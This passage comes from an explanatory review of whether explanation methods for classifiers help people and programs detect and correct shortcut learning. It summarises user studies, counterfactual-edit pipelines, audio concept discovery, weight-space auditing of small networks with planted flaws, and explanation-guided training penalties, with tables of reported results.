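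The researchers also tested whether more faithful methods were more useful, measuring faithfulness by how far the score fell when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels. They found no sign that they were, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. This does not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the six methods also differ in how detailed and noisy their heatmaps are, and deletion tests can misjudge faithfulness, as in the earlier example where random words beat two explanation methods.

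Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided both problems by constructing the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated classifier would label artificial curves. Depending on their group, participants saw highlighting that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the curve that determined the label. They predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore seems to matter to people when the explanations are otherwise alike, although small differences in faithfulness may not.

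Fel later reviewed the evidence in a doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), and concluded that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. The thesis also presents CRAFT, a method meant to show what the network responds to as well as where. It automatically extracts concepts from the network, such as a recurring texture or body part, and estimates how important each one is.

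### The VisionLogic study

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used almost the same procedure to test three concept-based methods, CRAFT, ACE and their own, also called VisionLogic. VisionLogic first finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the network's prediction. For each feature, it then blurs parts of the photograph until the feature switches off, and draws a box around the blurred area. The results come from 465 people recruited through the online platform Prolific.

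On the husky and wolf task, people who saw VisionLogic's explanations reached 91.0% accuracy by the third session, compared with 70.3% for people without explanations, 74.6% with ACE and 65.3% with CRAFT. Averaged over all three sessions, people with VisionLogic scored 17 percentage points higher than people without explanations. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly 7 to 27 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

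VisionLogic's 91% accuracy does not show that it is better than Grad-CAM, which reached 84% in the earlier study. Geng and colleagues did not include a group that saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and people without explanations also did better in their study than in the earlier one, perhaps because they studied 30 photographs instead of 15. VisionLogic's utility score was 1.25, lower than Grad-CAM's 1.34.

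CRAFT's utility score was only 0.89, although this was not significantly different from the score with no explanations. To make the comparison fair, the researchers showed all three methods' concepts as boxes, which may have suited VisionLogic better than the other two. Still, the result does not support the idea that adding concepts to an explanation is enough to make a shortcut easier to notice.

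In a second task, with otters and beavers, VisionLogic scored 1.10. People without explanations already averaged 89%, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12. VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanations. The third task again used kit foxes and red foxes, and as in the earlier study, no method beat showing no explanations. This version was evidently much easier, since people without explanations reached 84% in the last session, compared with 59% in the earlier study.

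### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

A person can learn to predict a classifier's output without concluding that the classifier is flawed. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to make that judgment directly. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

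One model was normal. Another had learned from photographs in which each of ten breeds always appeared on its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua. The ratings for these two models were:

| Heatmaps | Normal model, median | Normal model, mean | Spurious model, median | Spurious model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
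| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

People rated the flawed model much lower than the normal one when shown plain gradients or SmoothGrad, but about the same when shown Integrated Gradients.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network whose last layer they had reset, one trained on random labels, and one applied to breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers therefore conclude that people rely primarily on the predictions, even when they have heatmaps.

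This conclusion fits the spurious model less well. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the model's predictions were probably mostly correct and gave participants little reason for suspicion. For each kind of heatmap, most participants said they chose their rating because the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The heatmaps therefore seem to have influenced the ratings, although the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended the model. The study had no group without heatmaps, so the artificial backgrounds themselves may also have made people suspicious.

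### With and without a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group without explanations and varied whether people knew what to look for. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group explicitly about possible spurious features and did not tell the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV's concept scores, the training images that influence functions ranked highest, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

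| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw TCAV scores conclusively rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2.

But explanations did make some difference to people who had not been warned. Their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. People shown SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the spurious model one point lower than they rated the normal one. Influence functions lowered the rating of both models equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart. A median of 3 would be no protection if the company sold every model that testers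 did not reject, but it could be useful if a lukewarm rating led to further tests.

The warning did not help people who saw only predictions. They gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3. Knowing that a model might rely on a tag is of little use without a way to check. TCAV may have helped most because it gives each named concept a separate score, so a person who knows about the tag can look up its score. With a heatmap, they have to judge from the colours whether the tag matters, and in the earlier comparisons, heatmaps often marked a tag that the network ignored.

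Some later studies routinely warn participants about spurious features. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions first describe a wolf classifier that relies on snow, then ask people to mark concepts that seem irrelevant. For one of the two models, the researchers had also added some possibly spurious concepts to the list. Such a study can measure whether people recognise a suspicious concept when they are looking for one, but not whether they would have become suspicious without the warning.

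### What people need to see

The husky and wolf tasks made the flaw unusually easy to find. Every photograph has a background, so participants could see whether there was snow in any photograph they studied. In the studies by Colin and Geng, participants saw many photographs in which the background suggested one animal but the photograph showed the other, so they could test a guess about the snow.

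A hospital tag appears only in some images, so a user may never examine one that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues add that, to reveal the shortcut, the heatmap must also be for the class that was associated with the tag in training. An engineer who looked only at heatmaps for other classes could miss the shortcut even if the method were perfectly faithful. A blurred background is even harder to notice because there is no distinct object for the heatmap to highlight.

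People also have to recognise that the feature they see is a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed people a simulated classifier that judged whether trespassers on a railway were in danger. They explained each decision with other images that activated the classifier in a similar way. These images shared the features the classifier used and varied in the others. For example, if the classifier relied on the scenery, all the images had the same scenery.

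Participants gave better ratings when the images shared relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks. They should have given worse ratings when the images shared the irrelevant background, since this was evidence of a shortcut, but they generally did not mind it and sometimes preferred it. Matching backgrounds may have made the images look closer to the original, which participants seem to have taken as a sign of precision.

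### Prediction, naming and trust

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different things. Asking people to predict the classifier's outputs is the most objective measure, since researchers can compare each prediction with the actual output. But it shows whether people noticed a shortcut only if the test includes enough images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose 95% of the test photographs show wolves with snow or huskies without it, and the classifier relies only on the snow. Someone who believes the classifier recognises the animals would still predict 95% of its outputs correctly. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

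A person who can predict a classifier's labels may still be unable to say what the classifier uses. In Baer and colleagues' study with artificial curves, some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what determined them. A developer who made this mistake might remove the wrong feature from the training data. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants predicted well above chance.

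Asking people to name the feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2016, is closer to what a developer needs, but it can give less favourable results for explanations. Leon Sixt and others asked people to identify the attributes that biased a model, using artificial images so that the correct answers were known. According to Colin and colleagues, people shown concept-based explanations or altered versions of the images did no better than a group without explanations. A weakness of asking people to name the feature is that they may mention the background whenever a heatmap touches it. Neither the 2016 experiment nor the two later husky and wolf studies included a sound classifier for comparison.

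Trust ratings are the least direct measure of understanding. A person might give a low rating because they have found the shortcut, because the heatmap looks messy, or because they distrust all classifiers. The low ratings for the normal model with Integrated Gradients in 2020 were probably due to one of the last two reasons. Extra material can also raise ratings. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examined whether adding details such as accuracy statistics to an explanation makes people see a biased model as fair and useful, and concluded that such details lead to unjustified support for the model.

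In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted the labels only when the explanations were fully correct. Someone who doesn't know whether an explanation is correct therefore can't rely on the feeling that it makes sense.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead have a language model read the explanations and try to predict the classifier's outputs, as a human participant would. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make these predictions without using the explanations. A high score may then reflect what the model inferred from the inputs alone, and wouldn't show that the explanations help people notice a flaw.

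## Testing a suspected feature by changing the input or the network

People can check an explanation by changing the feature it points to and rerunning the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand with the source tag on the horse photographs. In several newer projects, programs propose the suspicious features, and in some they also make the changes. Other researchers change the network's internal values or weights.

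### Text patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that searches for shortcuts in a text classifier, then edits them out of the text to see whether the predictions change. Their main task is natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They trained two widely used language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task. The program works in five steps:

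1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that recur. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair. This produced 625 patterns.
2. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges near-duplicates. This left 172.
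3. The program tests each pattern for a statistical association with one of the classes, repeats the test on pairs it had set aside, and selects ten patterns.
4. It takes pairs in which the pattern points to the wrong class and checks whether the network chooses that class more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences are related. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, Qwen3-32B checks the relationship, and the network classifies both versions.

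The third step measures association by the odds ratio. For a pattern $b$ and a class $y$, this is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,\big(1 - P(y \mid b)\big)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,\big(1 - P(y \mid \text{not } b)\big)}.$$

For hypotheses with a negation word such as "not" or "never", the odds ratio for contradiction was 2.86. About 53% of those pairs were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the rest. This describes the data and would be the same for any network. The last step concerns the network itself:

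$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\, p\big(y \mid x_j^{\mathrm{cf}}\big) - p\big(y \mid x_j\big) \Big].$$

Here $x_j$ is an original pair, $x_j^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the edited version, and $p$ is the probability the network gives to the class associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) measures a shortcut's strength by the same kind of shift.

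The table shows five of the ten patterns. The changes appear to be those for BERT.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Change in percentage points | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
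| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

All ten patterns passed the fourth step for both networks, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern in the table, which has the highest odds ratio, as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee that a network uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this pattern is better described as unconfirmed than unused. Its average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation words, and they calculate that with only 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

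The nine confirmed patterns also represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts. Three measure word overlap in slightly different ways, and five involve words such as "no", "never" or "always". When several patterns occur in one pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so any of them may have caused the change in probability.

An edit can also change the meaning by accident. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited pairs and judged that five had drifted towards "neutral". On such pairs, an accurate network's probability for the original class should fall. Five pairs in 50 could lower the average by as much as 10 points, more than several of the effects in the table, although the reviewer considered the five borderline. RoBERTa serves as a control because it received the same edited pairs. Its probability hardly moved for the fourth pattern in the table, so those edits probably left the meaning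 intact, and BERT's fall of 6.8 points needs another explanation, such as reliance on the pattern.

The evidence about word overlap is harder to interpret, because removing the overlap means rewriting much of the sentence, and even a reader who doesn't rely on overlap might be less sure that a heavily paraphrased hypothesis follows. A separate test set called HANS helps because it includes pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. BERT classified only 9.5% of these pairs correctly, and RoBERTa 80.5%. BERT clearly relied on overlap and RoBERTa did so much less, although the edits had confirmed the pattern for both.

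The program also examined classifiers that detect toxic online comments, and confirmed all ten patterns it selected. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Sounds that decide a classification

Recordings are harder to search than text, because nobody can write a line of code that returns "true" when a clip contains laughter. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start from an explanation of each clip and turn it into words:

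1. Divide the clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence random sets of them, and run the classifier on each altered copy. As in LIME, a surrogate model learns to predict the output from the list of silenced segments. Here it is a random forest, which scores each segment's importance.
2. Keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models, which can describe recordings, say what they hear in the remaining sound.
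4. For each of the six, have a text model condense the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts that recur within the class and are absent from the others.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models led to it.

To test the method, they trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they built one training set in which every clip of that class also contained a second sound, and another in which that sound never occurred. They then took the classifier trained with the second sound and tested it on clips with and without that sound. Each score below is the average of the recall on the class and the recall on everything else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

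| Class and added sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

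The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the added sound, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that they had learned the shortcut. For liquids, the share of liquid clips that the classifier recognised fell by about 54 percentage points. These clips accounted for the whole drop in performance, because the clips from the other classes were identical in both tests. The method named three of the four shortcuts. For wind it produced only "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the clips to understand what that meant.

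The dog classifier did equally well with and without the clock, so it served as a negative control. The method correctly produced no clock-related concept. This is only one case, and the method failed to name the wind, so it might have missed the clock even if the classifier had relied on it.

The clips with and without the added sound were different recordings, not edited versions of the same ones, so they may differ in other ways. The classifiers trained without the added sounds allow a rough correction. The one for birds scored 0.845 on windy clips and 0.762 on the others, so the windy clips may have been easier, and wind may account for only about half of the drop in the table. The applause classifier trained without laughter did worse on clips that contained it, so the table probably understates how much the other applause classifier relies on laughter. A more direct test would be to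 mix laughter into recordings of dogs and cars and count how many the classifier then labels "applause".

Bolaños and colleagues also point out that the shortcut concepts never appeared for classifiers trained without the added sounds. But the clips they explained for those classifiers did not contain the sounds, so the concepts were unlikely to appear anyway. Explaining the same clips containing laughter for both applause classifiers would be more informative, because the captioning models might pick out laughter even when the classifier does not use it, much as heatmaps highlighted watermarks that the network had no reason to use.

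Agreement among the captioning models does not prove that a concept is correct. For one applause classifier, four of the six models led to the concept "beep". Half of the explained clips contained music, and the researchers think that silencing most of a clip cut the music into short bursts that sounded like beeps. The voting rule can also discard correct concepts. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced all the expected concepts by itself, apparently including the one for wind.

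### Several shortcuts in one image classifier

In their work on multiple shortcut groups, Achara and colleagues compare the classifier with an attribute model and a reference model to map the suspicious areas in each picture, then sort the maps into eight recurring patterns. For a hair-colour classifier that had learned to use gender, one pattern was typical of a group of faces, mostly of blond men. The classifier got nine of the ten most representative pictures wrong. In chest X-rays, where sex was the planted shortcut, the suspicious areas lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs.

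A high value on such a map does not show that the classifier uses that area, because it can also arise when the classifier and the attribute model both give the area less importance than expected. Achara and colleagues therefore covered an eighth of each picture: either the suspicious areas, those linked to the intended task, or random ones. They measured accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of pictures (one such group might be waterbirds on land). The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for one type of network, a vision transformer.

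| Pictures | Measure | Suspicious areas covered | Random areas covered | Task areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Gap | +0.9 | +12.3 | +40.3 |
| Birds | Accuracy | +1.1 | −2.6 | −18.5 |
| Faces | Gap | +4.4 | +8.8 | +50.7 |
| Faces | Accuracy | −0.8 | −1.8 | −12.5 |
| Chest X-rays | Gap | −7.3 | +23.2 | +21.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | +1.1 | −6.5 | −11.3 |

Covering the task areas reduced accuracy the most, which is good evidence that the classifier uses them. The evidence about the suspicious areas is weaker. If the classifier depends on them, covering them should narrow the gap, but it did so only for the X-rays. The bird classifier certainly used the background, since its gap was 42 points, compared with 6 for a network trained on balanced data. But the mask covered only an eighth of the picture, so most of the water or forest was still visible.

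Changing the network's internal values worked better. At each location $i$ in the picture, Achara and colleagues multiplied these values by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - s_i)(1 + t_i),$$

where $s_i$ is how suspicious the location is and $t_i$ is how strongly it is linked to the task, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This narrowed the gap by 9.7 points for birds, 12.8 for X-rays and 4.0 for faces. When they shuffled the suspicious locations at random, the gap widened by 7.1 points for birds and hardly changed for the other two, so the location mattered. The comparison is not exact, however, because the shuffled version only weakened areas, while the real one also strengthened those linked to the task.

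### Reports written from generated images

The DEXTER method (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no photographs. It adjusts the words of a prompt for an image generator until the classifier responds strongly to the resulting pictures. A language model then captions 50 of these pictures and writes a report on which features the classifier seems to rely on. To see whether the reports would describe a bias, the researchers trained a classifier to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data in which the younger group was mostly male and the older mostly female.

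Not all of the evaluations of the reports concern faithfulness. People who knew about the biases in the data rated the reports about 4 out of 5. The reports also closely resembled ones that the same language model wrote from the training photographs, but a report can describe the training data accurately without describing what the classifier learned from it.

In a test that does involve the classifier, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt and found that the classifier responded more strongly to the new images. This suggests that the language model had not invented the cue. But adding a word to a prompt can change the whole image, and the cue's effect in a generated image may differ from its effect in a photograph. Pasting the cue into real photographs of another class would show whether it affects the classifier's response to photographs.

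### Malamutes, huskies and people

Some methods identify concepts in a network's internal values instead of marking pixels. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, applied one to an ImageNet network that distinguishes Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies, two similar breeds of sled dog. They collected up to 60 pictures that the network assigned to a breed and broke down the internal values that supported this answer into six components. To show what each component represents, they searched for the small piece of a photograph that matched it best.

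The components for both breeds were mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur, and the two sets of pictures looked almost the same. The explanation for malamutes also failed a test in which Herdt and Otero Baguer joined its six pieces into one picture. The network gave that picture a probability of only 0.14 for "malamute" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog", so the six pieces represented a generic dog rather than a malamute.

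To find what separates the two breeds, they then trained a linear classifier on the internal values. The classifier gives each location a score $z = w \cdot x + b$, which is positive if the values $x$ there favour "malamute" over "husky". They kept only the locations with positive scores, weighted them by $z$, and extracted six components again. Three of the new components for malamutes showed a dog's feet on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads. A picture made from the new pieces raised the probability of "malamute" to 0.50.

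People and grass are irrelevant to a dog's breed, so the researchers pasted a person into the bottom right corner of 60 pictures that the network had classified as huskies. They also tried a black patch of the same shape to measure how much of the effect came from covering part of the picture.

| Picture | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
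| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |

Adding the cut-out person erased the network's average preference for "husky", while the black patch had little effect. This supports the hypothesis that the network uses people as evidence for malamutes, but the researchers used only one cut-out person, taken from a picture that the network classified as a malamute. Something else about the cut-out, such as its colours, might have caused the shift. Testing cut-outs of several people from other pictures, and of objects of similar size, would help rule this out. The averages also do not show how many of the 60 pictures changed class, and nobody tested the grass.

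In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues changed the inside of a network. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal values as many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and estimated how much each feature affected the output. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A person picked out the influential features that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as ones that responded to gendered words. When the researchers switched these features off, the classifier did much better on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. This kind of test does not require rewriting the biographies, but it depends on a person interpreting the features correctly.

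### Reading the weights

A network's weights determine everything it does, so in principle one could find a shortcut by reading them. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tried this with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. The networks they examined have 433 to 4,801 parameters. Each takes eight numbers describing a radiotherapy request and routes the request to either automated planning or a physicist. A written four-rule protocol determines the right answer.

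The researchers planted flaws in 18 of the networks. In 12 of them, one rule applied during training only when another rule did too, so a network could ignore the first rule and still classify every training example correctly. For example, it could identify requests that broke a limit on the dose to the jaw by checking only another limit that they also broke. Three networks learned a threshold that was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose, and three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour volumes that led to the wrong decision.

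Claude received the protocol and the weights, but no data, and it could not run the network or any other program. It had to state each flaw as a condition on the inputs and propose the smallest correction to the weights. Nusrat and Nusrat then tested its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%) and missed two of the triggers. It repaired all 16, typically by changing three parameters. These repairs are strong evidence that it had located the flaw, since changing three arbitrary parameters would be unlikely to correct the decisions.

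It was less good at recognising sound networks and, without being pressed for an answer, cleared only two of the five that had no planted flaw. Simpler methods also did well. A statistic that looks for inputs with unusually weak connections found the ignored rules, although the researchers chose it knowing what kind of flaw to expect. Comparing each network's decisions with the protocol revealed every flaw. This was possible because the protocol gives the right answer for every request, but no such rule exists for telling wolves from huskies.

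Photographs add a difficulty because the effect of a shortcut depends on the pictures as well as the weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved reading, repairing or building small networks. The model could write programs and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer, but only 514 of the 742 (69%) in which the answer depends on real data it had not seen. In this second group, it failed 41% of the problems where it never ran the network and 20% of those where it did, though the problems also differed in other ways.

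This limit is changing quickly. GPT-6 Astra solved one of 15 problems with unseen photographs, chosen from the problems on which it did worst, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14. But the benchmark measures general skill with weights rather than the ability to find shortcuts, and its networks are far smaller than most image classifiers in use.

### How an intervention can mislead

A classifier may use a feature even if removing it changes nothing, as in the example with two patches of snow. Something similar probably happened when Ravuru and Srivastava applied their program to film reviews. The program selected patterns such as the presence of "terrible" or "excellent", and removing them changed the predicted probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier had learned to ignore these words. But GPT-4o had to keep each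 review as positive or negative as before, so other words in the review, which averaged 231 words in one of the two collections, still conveyed the opinion. A classifier that just counted positive and negative words could have shown equally small changes.

Adding a feature to pictures that lack it, as with the person in the husky pictures, avoids this problem. Such a test can show that the feature can change the output, but not how often it does so in ordinary pictures, where other evidence may outweigh it.

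An altered input may also be so unlike real ones that the classifier's response means little. When Achara and colleagues covered many small squares instead of fewer large ones, random masks sometimes did more damage than masks over the areas the classifier supposedly needed. Herdt and Otero Baguer joined pieces of six pictures that an ImageNet network had classified as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, and the network classified the result as a basketball. They use such pictures to test their explanations, but acknowledge that the same procedure can produce misleading inputs on purpose. A control with a similar but irrelevant change, like the black patch, shows how much of the effect comes from the alteration itself.

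Finally, researchers can only test features that somebody or something has proposed. Ravuru and Srivastava's program can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it cannot find a shortcut based on topic or writing style. The audio method depends on what the captioning models can name, and Achara and colleagues have to examine one known attribute at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 patterns proposed for one part of a collection of answers that people had rated as better or worse, and none passed the statistical tests. They could not tell whether that part contained no spurious patterns or only ones that their code could not express.

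## Whether correcting an explanation corrects the classifier

If a heatmap shows what a classifier uses, then training the classifier until its heatmaps no longer highlight the snow should stop it from labelling huskies in snow as wolves. Trying to correct a classifier this way is therefore another test of whether explanations match behaviour. Crowd workers changed the data directly when they deleted words from the newsgroup messages, and researchers changed the network directly when they removed the text-sensitive parts of CLIP. Explanation-guided training instead trains the classifier to produce different explanations, on the assumption that its behaviour will change too.

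### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this kind of training. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each training picture, and the network pays a penalty for having large gradients there:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

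The first term is the usual classification error, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for picture $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked pixel $d$ of picture $n$ as irrelevant, so the term includes only the gradients at marked pixels. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

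To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same type of network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level without squares. This is good evidence of a repair because it is based on the network's answers to pictures where the shade no longer helps, rather than on its heatmaps.

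Choosing $\lambda_1$ by the best held-out accuracy, as is usual for such settings, doesn't work here because the held-out pictures usually contain the same shortcut, which favours a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

Another version of the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It trains a second network with a penalty wherever the first had large gradients, then a third that avoids the gradients of both, and so on. On the digits with squares, the second network already reached the normal accuracy. Someone still has to decide which network is right for good reasons, and in some pictures the last network went back to using the square.

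### How a classifier can satisfy the penalty and keep the feature

A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so a network can have zero gradients at the snow pixels and still depend on the snow. Suppose every training photograph has either full snow ($s = 1$) or none ($s = 0$). Let the log-odds of "wolf" be 4 for any $s$ above 0.6 and −4 for any $s$ below 0.4, with a steep rise in between. The slope is zero at both values that occur in the data, so the penalty on these gradients is zero, but removing the snow still lowers the probability of "wolf" from 98% to 2%.

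*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows a similar failure in a classifier with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. The penalty made the irrelevant input's gradient zero locally, but the boundary between the classes still curved, so the input still affected predictions overall. Strongly smoothing the classifier fixed this. Another option is to train the network to give the same answer when the irrelevant input actually changes, but finding the most harmful change is hard when there are many irrelevant inputs, such as thousands of background pixels.

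The marks can also miss part of the feature. If photographs taken in snow have a bluish tint, the tint covers the animal as well as the background. A network could then ignore every background pixel and still detect snow from the colour of the fur.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially expected that a network whose heatmaps highlighted the right regions would also do better on new data. In one task, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays on which experts had boxed the signs of disease. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view (front to back or back to front), while in the test data most came from the other.

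They compared Ross's penalty with several alternatives. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the box. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for the full X-ray and for a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. The simplest alternative is to train only on the shuffled copies. The scores below are the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

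| Training | Score, view misleading | Overlap, view misleading | Score, view uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

ActDiff improved the predictions the most, although its heatmaps matched the boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions only reached chance level. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals, both methods improved the heatmaps and the predictions, but training on shuffled copies gave the best predictions without clearly better heatmaps.

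The X-ray view may be a particularly hard shortcut for these methods because it changes the whole image, including the lungs inside the box. Viviano and colleagues also note that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether the result depends on the kind of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the ten kinds of item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Whichever shortcut they used, it matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures.

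They added one of four terms to the training loss, each using the outline of the item. Two terms act on the gradients. "Invariance" penalises gradients outside the outline, and "alignment" rewards heatmaps that resemble it. The other two use altered pictures. "Sufficiency" also trains the network to recognise the item on a plain background, and "uncertainty" trains it to make no confident prediction when the item is hidden.

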